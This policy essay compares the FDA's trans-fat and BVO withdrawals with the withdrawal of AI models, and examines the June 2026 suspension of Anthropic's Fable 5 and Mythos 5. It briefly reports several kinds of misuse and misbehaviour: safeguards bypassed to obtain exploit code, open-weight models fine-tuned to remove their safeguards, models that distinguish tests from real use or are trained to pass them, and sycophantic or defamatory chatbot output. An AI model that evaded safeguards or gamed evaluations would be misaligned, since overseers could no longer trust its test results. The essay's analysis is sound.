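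Governments can also limit the trans fat itself. *TFA implementation case studies* (2023), from the public health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, gives two best-practice policies: a ban on PHOs as an ingredient, or a limit of 2 grams of industrial trans fat per 100 grams of fat in any food. The organisation's checklist for legislators, *Policy Inventory for Effective Trans Fat Regulations* (2023), also accepts the two together. An ingredient ban depends on how a manufacturer made the fat, while a limit depends on what is in the food. A regulator can similarly define a class of AI models by where they came from or what they do.

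### An order that named two products

The US government avoided the problem in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models by name. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the order required a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Naming the models was quick and left little doubt about which ones the order covered.

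But a list of names does not cover other models with the same abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the hacking ability at issue was widely available elsewhere, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but if it was right, the government had closed only one of several sources of the ability.

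The law firm Mayer Brown also found the order unusual. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that if the models themselves were the controlled item, this would be the first time the department had controlled a model rather than its weights or source code. It adds that the department could later publish technical parameters for the models that concern it. Those parameters would identify which models are covered, as iodine value did for oils.

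A regulator could define a class by the model's weights, its lineage (the models it was trained from), a capability above a set threshold, or a measured behavioral tendency. The table shows which related products an order against one model would also cover under each definition.

| Related product | Same weights | Same lineage | Capability above a threshold | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
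| Same weights, different safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes, if testers switch the safeguards off | Only if it shows the same fault |
| New snapshot under the old name | No | Usually | Usually | Only if the fault remains |
| Customer's fine-tuned version | No | Yes | Usually | Only if the fault remains |
| Model trained on its outputs | No | Only if outputs count as ancestry | If it learned enough | If it learned the fault |
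| Unrelated competitor | No | No | If it is as capable | If it has the same fault |
| Downloaded copy, unaltered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the fault came from the original product's settings |

### Models with the same weights

The easiest of these questions is whether two models have identical weights, because a computer can compare the files. It is harder to decide whether models with identical weights should be treated the same way.

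Anthropic said at release that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public. When its safety classifiers detected a request about hacking, or about most kinds of biology and chemistry, they passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Mythos 5 had no such safeguard for hacking, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that kept the hacking safeguards but removed the biology ones. In more than 95 per cent of sessions, Fable 5's classifiers did not intervene, and it performed essentially the same as Mythos 5.

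A class defined by weights would include all three versions. That makes sense if the regulator fears what the model could do when its safeguards fail, but it is too broad if the fault lies in one product's safeguards. In practice, the government regulated a combination of weights, safeguards and users. Two weeks after the order, it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, the other released version, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but returned first, presumably because the government had approved everyone who would use it.

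A class defined by weights can also be too narrow, because any further training changes them. A single model name can cover several sets of weights. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its schedule of model retirements, gives different dates for different versions of GPT-4o. "chatgpt-4o-latest" left the company's application programming interface (API) on 17 February 2026. The shutdown date for the original May 2024 snapshot was 23 October 2026, and for some audio versions it is 20 January 2027. The schedule, whose latest entry is from July 2026, has no date for the August 2024 snapshot.

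An order to withdraw "GPT-4o" would therefore have to specify the versions. In April 2025, an order that gave only the name would have covered both the unusually sycophantic update and the earlier version that OpenAI restored to replace it.

### Fine-tuned versions and other descendants

Many customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. A class defined by lineage would include these fine-tuned versions. OpenAI already retires models by lineage for commercial reasons, since a customer's fine-tuned version stops working when the company retires the base model. Its schedule for October 2026 included fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with a recommended base model to replace each. Customers who want to repeat their training on OpenAI's self-serve platform have only until 6 January 2027, when the company will stop accepting new jobs there.

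A descendant may lose its parent's fault or acquire new ones. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A customer could also train a fault out. The FDA's approach to raw materials, judging the finished ingredient whatever went into it, seems sensible here too. But someone would have to test each descendant, and a popular model may have thousands.

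The lineage of a model outside the developer's servers can be difficult to trace. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), checking whether two particular models were trained independently takes little compute, but mapping every model on the hosting site Hugging Face would take millions of such checks. Most existing methods also fail when someone has merged several models into one, and they are not designed to handle deliberate attempts to hide a model's origins.

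Distillation is harder still. A developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers, without seeing the original weights. Anthropic tries to detect this and passes suspicious requests to its weaker model, partly because the copy could have much of the original's ability and none of its safeguards. If a regulator counted any model trained on another's outputs as its descendant, the rule would cover these copies, but it might also cover much of the industry, since developers train on web text and a lot of it now comes from chatbots.

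The Harvard Law Review essay is sceptical of the related argument that giving customers access to a model is equivalent to exporting it, because they can distil it. Export rules do not treat showing a foreigner the machine-readable form of a program as an export, even though a determined programmer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

### Capabilities and behaviour

A class defined by capability would cover distilled copies and competitors without regulators having to trace their origins. Regulators have often used training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a proxy for capability. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, point out that a small model with well-chosen training can outperform a larger one. It is also unclear which stages of training to count, and developers can improve a model's capabilities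 after training. The relation between compute and capability changes whenever somebody finds a better way to train, unlike the relation between iodine value and trans fat in a hydrogenated oil, which is fixed by chemistry.

Testing capability directly is better, but the result depends on what the regulator tests. In Anthropic's trials, classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, although the testers did not try to get around them. Anthropic described Mythos 5, which has the same weights, as the strongest model in the world at cybersecurity. A regulator would have to specify whether a threshold applied to the weights or to the product.

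For downloadable models, the threshold has to apply to the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring what a well-resourced attacker could get from an open-weight model after fine-tuning it, and setting a lower threshold than for a model on the developer's servers. They would also consider how well a society can defend itself, so the same model might be acceptable in one country and not in another. That is sensible risk management, but such a threshold would be harder to enforce than an iodine value of 4, which is the same everywhere.

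High capability is not a harm in itself. A model's skill at finding flaws in a hospital's software can help an attacker exploit them, but it can also help the hospital repair them. All partially hydrogenated oils contained trans fat, the harmful substance, whereas a capability threshold would cover many models that had never hurt anyone.

A class defined by behaviour is the closest equivalent to a limit on trans fat in food. It might include any chatbot that agreed with a user's delusions in more than a set share of test conversations. Such a definition could have covered GPT-4o's April 2025 update but not the version before it, regardless of what either was called.

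Measuring sycophancy would be much less reliable than measuring trans fat. A chatbot's behaviour depends partly on its operator's instructions, so the same model could pass in one product and fail in another. Developers could also train a model to do well on the test without making it safer for users. Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, whereas an oil has the same iodine value in a laboratory as in a biscuit. Nobody has yet shown how well a sycophancy score predicts harm to users.

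The FDA's definition avoided some of these difficulties by combining origin with measurement. It used two criteria, whether the fat had been hydrogenated and its iodine value, and neither would have been enough alone. An order against an AI model could similarly cover the model and everything trained from its weights, except versions whose operators showed, on a specified test, that the fault was gone. A hospital could then keep a fine-tuned version that passed the test. The order would still not cover distilled copies or unrelated models with the same fault, and the regulator would need a separate finding for those.

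### Why food stock runs out and files do not

A precise definition is of limited use if nobody can find or remove the things it covers. The FDA did not have to collect every packet of biscuits, because the existing stock soon ran out and companies could make more only by running a factory that inspectors could visit. The agency said it would concentrate its enforcement on the manufacturers that had added PHOs to food, though distributors also remained legally responsible for what they sold. (It later let companies sell off some food made before the deadline.)

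Model weights do not deteriorate with age, and copying them leaves the original intact. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. The company could reverse its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model ran on servers it controlled. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A developer that keeps a model closed can still publish its weights later, but it cannot reverse that decision once they are public.

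Corrections have the same limitation. When a developer repairs a closed model, all its customers get the repaired version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it.

Some people also alter their copies to make them more dangerous. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Removing safeguards takes some skill, but once one competent team has done it and published the result, other people need very little skill to use the altered model.

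### Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio

Google's response to a complaint about Gemma, its family of open-weight models, shows how little a developer may withdraw. In autumn 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn accused the model of defamation. Senator Blackburn's office (2025) said that Gemma had made up criminal allegations against her and produced links to news articles that did not exist.

On 31 October Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, its website for building AI applications, "to prevent confusion", VentureBeat reported. Google said it had not intended Gemma for consumers with factual questions, according to Android Authority (2025). Developers could still use the model through the API, and *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* reported that the weights could still be downloaded.

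Google had therefore closed one route to the model, the one that people without technical knowledge were most likely to use. This was a fair response, because the harm arose when people treated a developer's tool as a source of facts. But the model had not changed, and anyone who built a public chatbot on it could have reproduced the problem.

Users later reported in the Google developer forum thread *Gemma 3 API not working* that Gemma 3 had stopped responding through the API, while the newer Gemma 4 still worked. Neither this nor the removal from AI Studio would have affected copies on other people's machines.

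### What hosts, licences and cloud companies can still do

Hosting sites have the most direct power over open weights after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that removing a model from a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. More determined people can find a copy elsewhere. A site can easily find exact duplicates of a banned file, but altered versions are harder to find. Developers can hide an identifying signal, or watermark, in a model, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning or compression.

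Sites in other countries may also refuse to cooperate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of open-weight models as an area of mutual interest, because the models spread across borders and no single developer can control them.

A licence can prohibit particular uses of a model. Established companies will usually comply because they can be sued, but a licence does little to stop criminals. In some licences, the developer also gives up the power it would need to withdraw the model. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which describes the rights it grants as irrevocable.

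Cloud companies have more influence over large models than small ones. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. If the main cloud companies refused to run one of these models, most people could no longer use it, even if they had the file. But a small model will run on a laptop. A cloud company may also be unable to tell which model a customer is running on rented chips, since Reuel and colleagues list classifying computing workloads as an unsolved problem.

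Where none of this is enough, Tse and colleagues say the response must move from the developer to the wider ecosystem. That could mean fixing software flaws that a model can exploit, or requiring companies that make DNA to order to check for dangerous sequences. These measures reduce the harm a model can do without removing any copies.

### Decisions that have to come before release

Nobody can recall open weights, so the developer has to decide whether to withhold them before publishing. Z.AI, the Chinese company that developed the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with the safety organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because it could be used for both attack and defence. Selected security partners tested it first, then other users got access, including through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The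 practice appears to be recent. Casper and colleagues found no mention of staged release in the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families of 2025, including Z.AI's GLM-4.5.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less dangerous knowledge for later users to bring out. In several studies, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models that developers had tried to make safe afterwards. The method is not dependable yet, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, and Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective.

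A developer can also publish only part of a model and keep some of its layers, the successive stages of calculation that produce an answer, on its own servers. Every copy then has to contact those servers to work, so switching off the servers would disable all the copies at once. Ordinary open weights can't be recalled this way. Casper and colleagues discuss partial publication as a temporary step before full release, but it has serious drawbacks. The constant communication slows the model down, and attackers can reconstruct the missing layers if the developer withholds only a small part.

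## Notice periods: what the time is for and what it costs

Anyone who withdraws a product also has to choose the date. In June 2015 the FDA gave food makers three years to stop using partially hydrogenated oils (PHOs). It later extended some of the deadlines, and the last passed in January 2021, five and a half years after the order. The agency estimated that the oils were causing at least several hundred deaths a year, and probably thousands, so it needed good reasons to wait.

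### How the FDA arrived at three years

In its tentative finding, the FDA (2013) already asked how long producers would need to reformulate their products, and whether some foods or small businesses would need longer. It estimated the initial cost of removing the oils at about $8 billion and suggested that a period of several years would spread the cost.

The FDA received replies over four months. According to its summary in the Federal Register, commenters proposed notice periods ranging from none to more than ten years. Some thought six months was enough for fried foods. Another said companies would need five years if the FDA still allowed low-level uses and ten if it did not.

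The best argument for a long notice period was the time it takes to produce replacement oils. An American farmer has to plant an oilseed crop about 18 months before a food maker can use the oil, because the crop must grow and then be stored, crushed, refined and delivered. One commenter said the oil industry would need at least three years to bring all the replacement oils to market, and others expected reformulation to take several years after that. Palm oil was an alternative, but a sudden rise in demand would probably have exceeded the sustainable supply.

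These delays came one after another, with small firms last. Medical Xpress' *Trans fat ban tests food companies, bakers* (2015) describes the Jarosch Bakery, a family business. Kenneth Jarosch planned to search his suppliers' ranges for shortenings made with other oils, and he worried that customers would not like the result. A bakery like his could not start testing until a supplier had something to sell it. Large companies could move much faster. One reformulated 187 product lines in less than a year for $25 million, according to the FDA's economic analysis of a later rule, *Direct Final Rule to Revoke Use of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in Foods*.

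The FDA gave everyone the same three years. Its main reason was that companies needed time to petition for the uses they wanted to keep, and the agency needed time to review the petitions. It said an additional benefit was that industry would have time to find substitutes, change recipes and labels, grow new crops and use up stock. The FDA did not explain in its order why three years was better than two or four.

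### What Congress added

According to Daily Intake, a food law blog, the order's finding that PHOs were not generally recognised as safe (GRAS) took effect immediately, even though companies had three years to comply. Food makers feared that customers would sue them over products sold during those three years. Representative Andy Harris of Maryland proposed an amendment to treat PHOs as GRAS until the compliance date, and the House Appropriations Committee approved it.

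Congress included a protection of this kind, worded differently, in its spending act for 2016. The version it passed in March 2018 said that until 18 June of that year, no partially hydrogenated oil would count as an unsafe additive and no food would count as adulterated because it contained one. It did not mention other claims, such as complaints about misleading labels.

A regulator that gave notice before withdrawing an AI model would create the same problem. Suppose it found a model unsafe in January but let customers keep using it until July. A hospital that used the model in March could face a lawsuit in which the regulator's finding was the main evidence. Legislators could protect such customers from lawsuits, but victims would lose more than they did with trans fat, because transcripts can tie a chatbot to a particular injury. A fairer law might protect customers who followed the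 regulator's instructions during the notice period and leave the developer liable.

### The extensions of 2018

In April 2018, less than two months before the deadline, trade associations wrote to the FDA that their members had replaced the oils in every use not covered by the Grocery Manufacturers Association (GMA) petition. But they said food already made had a shelf life of three to 24 months, so shops would still be selling some of it after the deadline. Companies would also need more time to replace the oils in the petitioned uses if the agency denied the petition.

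The FDA denied the petition in May and granted extra time for both purposes. The FDA's *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2018) gives these dates:

| Use of the oil | Last day for making food with it | Last day for food already made |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses | 18 June 2018 (unchanged) | 1 January 2020 |
| The three petitioned uses | 18 June 2019 | 1 January 2021 |

The FDA (2018) said the extra time would allow "an orderly transition in the marketplace". The need for it was foreseeable because the original order set a single date for making food and for selling it. A company whose product kept for two years would have had to stop making it in 2016 to be sure of selling it all by the deadline. If the FDA had set separate dates in 2015, it would not have had to revise the order a month before the deadline. Even the extension was shorter than the longest shelf life,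 since a product made in June 2018 might have kept until June 2020.

The petition caused a different delay. The FDA accepted that companies might not have looked for substitutes for the petitioned uses while it was considering their request. The review took almost all of the original three-year notice period, so for those uses, at least, most of that time went on waiting for an answer. By the end, the companies had made little progress. They told the agency that 12 months could be enough to reformulate, and it gave them 12 months.

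### A shorter period for brominated vegetable oil

The FDA allowed much less time when it removed brominated vegetable oil (BVO), which keeps the flavouring in citrus soft drinks from separating. BVO lost its GRAS status in 1970. The agency then permitted up to 15 parts per million under an interim regulation, at first for three years while scientists studied BVO's safety. In 1974 the agency removed the time limit, and the interim permission lasted until 2024.

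In 2022 government scientists published studies in which brominated vegetable oil damaged the thyroids of rats and left bromine in their bodies. The FDA proposed a ban in November 2023 and received just over 40 comments, all in favour. It published the final rule in July 2024. The rule took effect on 2 August, and companies had one more year to comply.

BVO got a shorter notice period than PHOs, although the evidence that it harmed people was weaker, because substitutes were already available. The FDA's *Revocation of Authorization for Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil in Food* (2024) notes that safe alternatives had long been in use, partly because the European Union, Japan and other places did not permit BVO in drinks. Many American manufacturers had already switched, and nobody had to plant new crops to supply the alternatives.

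The FDA also considered allowing three years instead of one, which its *Final Rule to Revoke Authorization of Use of Brominated Vegetable Oil* estimates would have cut the net cost from $620,000 to $350,000. The yearly figures in the same analysis imply that people would have consumed about 160,000 more ounces of BVO during the two additional years. The delay was therefore worthwhile only if an ounce of BVO did less than about $1.70 of harm. At the legal limit, an ounce was enough for roughly 1,900 litres of soft drink. The FDA did not put a money value on the harm, so this calculation cannot prove that one year was right, but companies had little to gain from more time.

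### A simple model of the best length

A notice period has two costs: the harm that the product does while it remains available, and the disruption that happens anyway because users have not had long enough to prepare. If T is the length of the notice, H(T) the harm done during it and D(T) the disruption left over, then the total cost is

C(T) = H(T) + D(T)

A longer notice period increases the harm and reduces the disruption. The best length is the one at which another day would add as much harm as the disruption it prevents. If even the first day would add more harm than the disruption it prevents, it is best to give no notice.

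For trans fat, the FDA's figures allow a rough calculation, with three assumptions:

- The agency's average estimate of the health benefits was $140 billion over 20 years, which is $7 billion a year if spread evenly. That is crude and probably too low for the early years, since the FDA gave later benefits less weight.
- Use falls in a straight line from the day of the order to zero on the last day of notice. Each extra year of notice then adds half a year's harm, or $3.5 billion.
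- Switching to other oils costs $8 billion if everyone does it at once, and 20 per cent less for each year of notice. The FDA assumed that rate in its analysis of the later rule, because technology improves and substitutes become easier to buy.

| Notice | Harm during notice ($bn) | Cost of switching ($bn) | Total ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 year | 3.5 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| 2 years | 7.0 | 5.1 | 12.1 |
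| 3 years | 10.5 | 4.1 | 14.6 |

On these figures, the savings from cheaper reformulation are far too small to justify the delay. But the table leaves out the effects of an overnight ban, before anyone had grown enough crops for the replacement oils. Three years of notice would have been better than none if it prevented at least $6.6 billion in losses from empty shelves, wasted stock and closed bakeries. That is about 4 per cent of a year's American sales of dry groceries, dairy and frozen foods, which the FDA put at $150 billion. Losses that large seem plausible, since nearly everyone ate something made with PHOs.

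The third year is harder to defend. It added $3.5 billion of harm and saved about $1 billion in switching costs, so it was worthwhile only if it also prevented at least $2.5 billion of disruption. By then, crops planted after the order could already have reached factories. Two years for most foods, with longer for the hardest cases, might well have been better.

The best notice period depends heavily on the estimate of harm, though. If we replace the $140 billion with $11 billion, the low end of the FDA's range for the health benefits, and keep the other assumptions, the best notice period is more than eight years. So the commenters who wanted no notice and those who wanted ten years could both have been reasoning sensibly from different beliefs about how many people trans fat killed.

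The straight-line decline is also a guess. Average intake of trans fat from PHOs had already fallen from 4.6 grams a day in the FDA's 2003 estimate to 1.3 in 2010 and 1.0 in 2012, a decline of roughly 12 to 16 per cent a year with no ban in force. If companies had kept using the oils at the old rate until the last few months, each additional year would have done nearly twice as much harm as the table shows.

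The FDA did a similar calculation for the later rule, which ended the remaining permitted uses in foods such as margarine and bread. Giving three years' notice instead of 135 days would have saved $18 million in costs and lost almost $123 million in health benefits. The agency treated the difference as two years, but it is closer to two years and eight months, so the agency probably understated the loss. By then most companies had stopped using PHOs and the replacements were easy to buy, so waiting longer would have saved little.

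The same analysis estimated that giving only small businesses two more years would have saved them about $4.1 million a year and cost about $620,000 a year in lost health benefits. The second figure is doubtful because it assumes that small firms' products make up 1 per cent of what people eat. The FDA derived that share for firms with fewer than five employees, but it expected up to 95 per cent of the affected manufacturers to be small. Still, it makes sense to give users more time if they cause little of the harm and find it hard to switch.

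### The same model for an AI system

The figures in this example are invented. Thousands of businesses use a model that also helps criminals commit fraud, and the fraud costs victims $500,000 a day. If the developer shut the model down overnight, the businesses would lose $60 million. Every two weeks of notice halves that loss, because the customers who depend on the model most are the first to start switching away from it.

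The fraud does not decline during the notice period. A baker giving up PHOs may as well start early, but a criminal has no reason to stop using the model before the last day, and an announcement that explains the problem may attract more criminals.

| Notice | Harm during notice ($m) | Disruption left ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 weeks | 7 | 30 | 37 |
| 4 weeks | 14 | 15 | 29 |
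| 6 weeks | 21 | 7.5 | 28.5 |
| 8 weeks | 28 | 3.8 | 31.8 |

The total cost is lowest, at about $28 million, with a little over five weeks' notice, though any notice period from four to six weeks costs nearly the same. Halving the daily harm lengthens the best notice period by only two weeks. But if the harm were more than about $3 million a day, the developer should shut the model down immediately.

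The developer can lower the total cost by handling the dangerous use separately. Suppose it could block 90 per cent of the fraud on the first day without affecting honest customers. The best notice period for everyone else would then be nearly 12 weeks, and the total cost would fall to about $5 million. In practice, a block would also stop some legitimate work, which would reduce the saving.

Estimating the daily harm is the hard part. For a model like GPT-4o, nobody has an estimate even as good as the FDA's very wide range for trans fat. A developer could at least work backwards, as in the BVO calculation, and calculate how large the harm would have to be to justify a shorter notice period.

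### What AI developers promise now

AI developers regularly retire models for commercial reasons, with standard notice periods. In its deprecation policy, OpenAI promises customers of its application programming interface (API) at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, such as coding or chat models. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. If a safety or compliance concern requires faster retirement, the company promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible.

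OpenAI often gives close to the minimum notice. On 11 June 2026, it announced that it would shut down the original GPT-5 snapshot six months later, on 11 December. It has gone further beyond the minimum for previews, giving three months' notice for both GPT-4.5-preview and o1-preview in 2025. Customers of its Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants, had a year's notice.

Other developers' promises have varied. In its 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Google promised at least two weeks for preview models on its Gemini API. For stable models on its cloud service, Google published a retirement date in advance, usually set for a year after release. A published date has an advantage over a promise of notice because customers can plan for the model's end before they build on it.

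People who use a chatbot directly tend to get less time than companies that use the API. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. But business and education customers who had built custom versions of ChatGPT on the model could keep using it in them until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Like the extra time for small bakeries, those seven extra weeks went to customers who had something to rebuild.

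Six months is a poor guide to how long a safety withdrawal should take. When a developer retires a harmless model, a longer notice period only means running it on chips the developer could use for something else. When the model is doing harm, a longer notice period prolongs the harm to other people. OpenAI's safety exception accounts for this difference, but it does not specify what counts as a safety concern or set a minimum notice period.

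### What customers do with the time

OpenAI expects customers to use the notice period to evaluate the replacement it recommends, test how their own software behaves with it, and complete the move. For example, a company whose product writes up doctors' appointments would run a few hundred old recordings through the new model and ask doctors to compare the notes. If the new model left out doses, the company would rewrite its instructions to the model and test again. It would also check the speed and price, and probably switch a few clinics before the rest. Much of this is skilled work that more computing power can't speed up, though a customer that already has good tests can do it far faster than one that has to write them first.

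Developers sometimes withdraw a model without recommending a replacement. OpenAI did this with its Sora 2 video models. In March 2026 it gave six months' notice of the shutdown, and customers had to find another supplier or drop the feature.

Customers also have to switch models often, whereas most food makers had to replace their PHOs only once. When OpenAI shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026, it advised users to switch to "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", which it then shut down in July. Customers who followed the advice had to move twice in about five months. This is tiresome, but it gives many customers recent practice, which reduces the notice they need.

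### Which reasons for delay apply to models

The main reason for notice that carries over from trans fat to AI models is the need to test substitutes. Neither a baker nor a software company can know that a replacement works until it has tried it in its own product. Testing is faster for software, usually taking weeks or months, because the replacement model is often already on sale and a failed test costs little. Customers in regulated fields may need longer, for example if a medical product needs a new safety assessment, which is the closest equivalent to relabelling food.

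Replacing an AI model has no direct equivalent to growing crops for replacement oils, since a company can open an account with another developer in minutes. A shortage is still possible if a very popular model is withdrawn and its customers all turn to the same few competitors, which may not have enough chips to serve them. That would justify moving customers in stages, but not an 18-month wait.

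Most of the FDA's extensions were meant to give companies time to clear existing stock, but a model that runs on its developer's servers leaves no stock behind. The developer can stop accepting new customers on the day of the announcement and stop serving existing ones on the last day of the notice period. Waiting would not get rid of downloaded copies of an open-weight model either.

The appeals process does apply to AI models, and the GMA's petition shows how it can go wrong. A customer that hopes for an exemption has little reason to prepare for losing the model, and will need more time if the decision comes late. A regulator could avoid this by setting itself a deadline to decide, perhaps a third of the way through the notice period, and by refusing to extend the period for customers who had not started testing a replacement. OpenAI already has a commercial form of exemption, since it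 may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. After a safety withdrawal, that arrangement would be reasonable only for a customer whose use did not cause the harm, and someone other than the seller should decide whether the customer qualifies.

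## Suspension without notice: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce forbade Anthropic to let foreigners use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. By about ten that night, Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone, without giving users notice. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had imposed the order "until further notice", but the department lifted it on 30 June, so this was a suspension.

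### How the order came about

Officials were uneasy about these models before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that in April Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to 12 American technology and financial companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release.

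Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. The company had told the government the date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

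Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy brought it up on a call about something else. A source in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Jassy also told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those from other companies.

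The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to pull the model. A person close to Anthropic told Cai and Haslett that officials first asked for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, at around noon and had him on the phone within 75 minutes. By the company's account, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Amodei took part in three calls with senior officials and did not agree to take them down. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Some later accounts attribute the 90-minute deadline to the letter, but the deadline had passed almost three hours before the letter arrived.

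By Sunday, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed the company to supply Mythos 5 to an approved list of organizations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

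### What Anthropic changed and promised

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier that Anthropic trained to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases and, like the earlier classifiers, passes the blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. The figure covers one known technique, so it does not measure how well the model would resist a new one. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

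Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick's letter ending the controls listed three commitments in more general terms: looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on release standards, and reporting malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who had represented a customer suing the government, says the precise terms remain secret. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

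### Why a rule about exports stopped Americans too

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can use one to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

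The letter led to a worldwide shutdown because of four facts:

1. Export rules cover software and technology as well as physical goods.
2. Under those rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
3. Lutnick's letter covered every destination and every "foreign person" wherever located, which included anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.
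4. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users those were.

The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka calls the last of these a privacy paradox. Anthropic did not collect its users' nationality, and if it had, the order would have disrupted far fewer people. But checking its own customers' passports might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that an American company's software could pass on requests from its foreign employees through the application programming interface (API). Anthropic would therefore have needed to know who was using products it did not run. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so Anthropic had a strong reason not to guess which users were foreign.

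The order was poorly suited to the alleged fault. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal who knew the bypass could lawfully have kept his access, but a hospital in Leeds could not. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, whom Lutnick did not exempt until 26 June. Rozenshtein noted that such a control could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

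It is also doubtful that the bureau had the power to do this. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things it might have been controlling. A model's weights are the clearest case of technology, but Fable 5's weights never left the servers that ran it, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to develop a cyberweapon, but a cake recipe would not. The letter appeared to cover the third, all use of the running model, for which the legal basis is weakest. Export rules have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them.

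The rules Lutnick cited were also an odd choice. One, as Harvard Law Review explains, concerns military-intelligence uses in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the letter applied to Canadians and identified no such use. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked the department whether it had first held the consultation this law requires.

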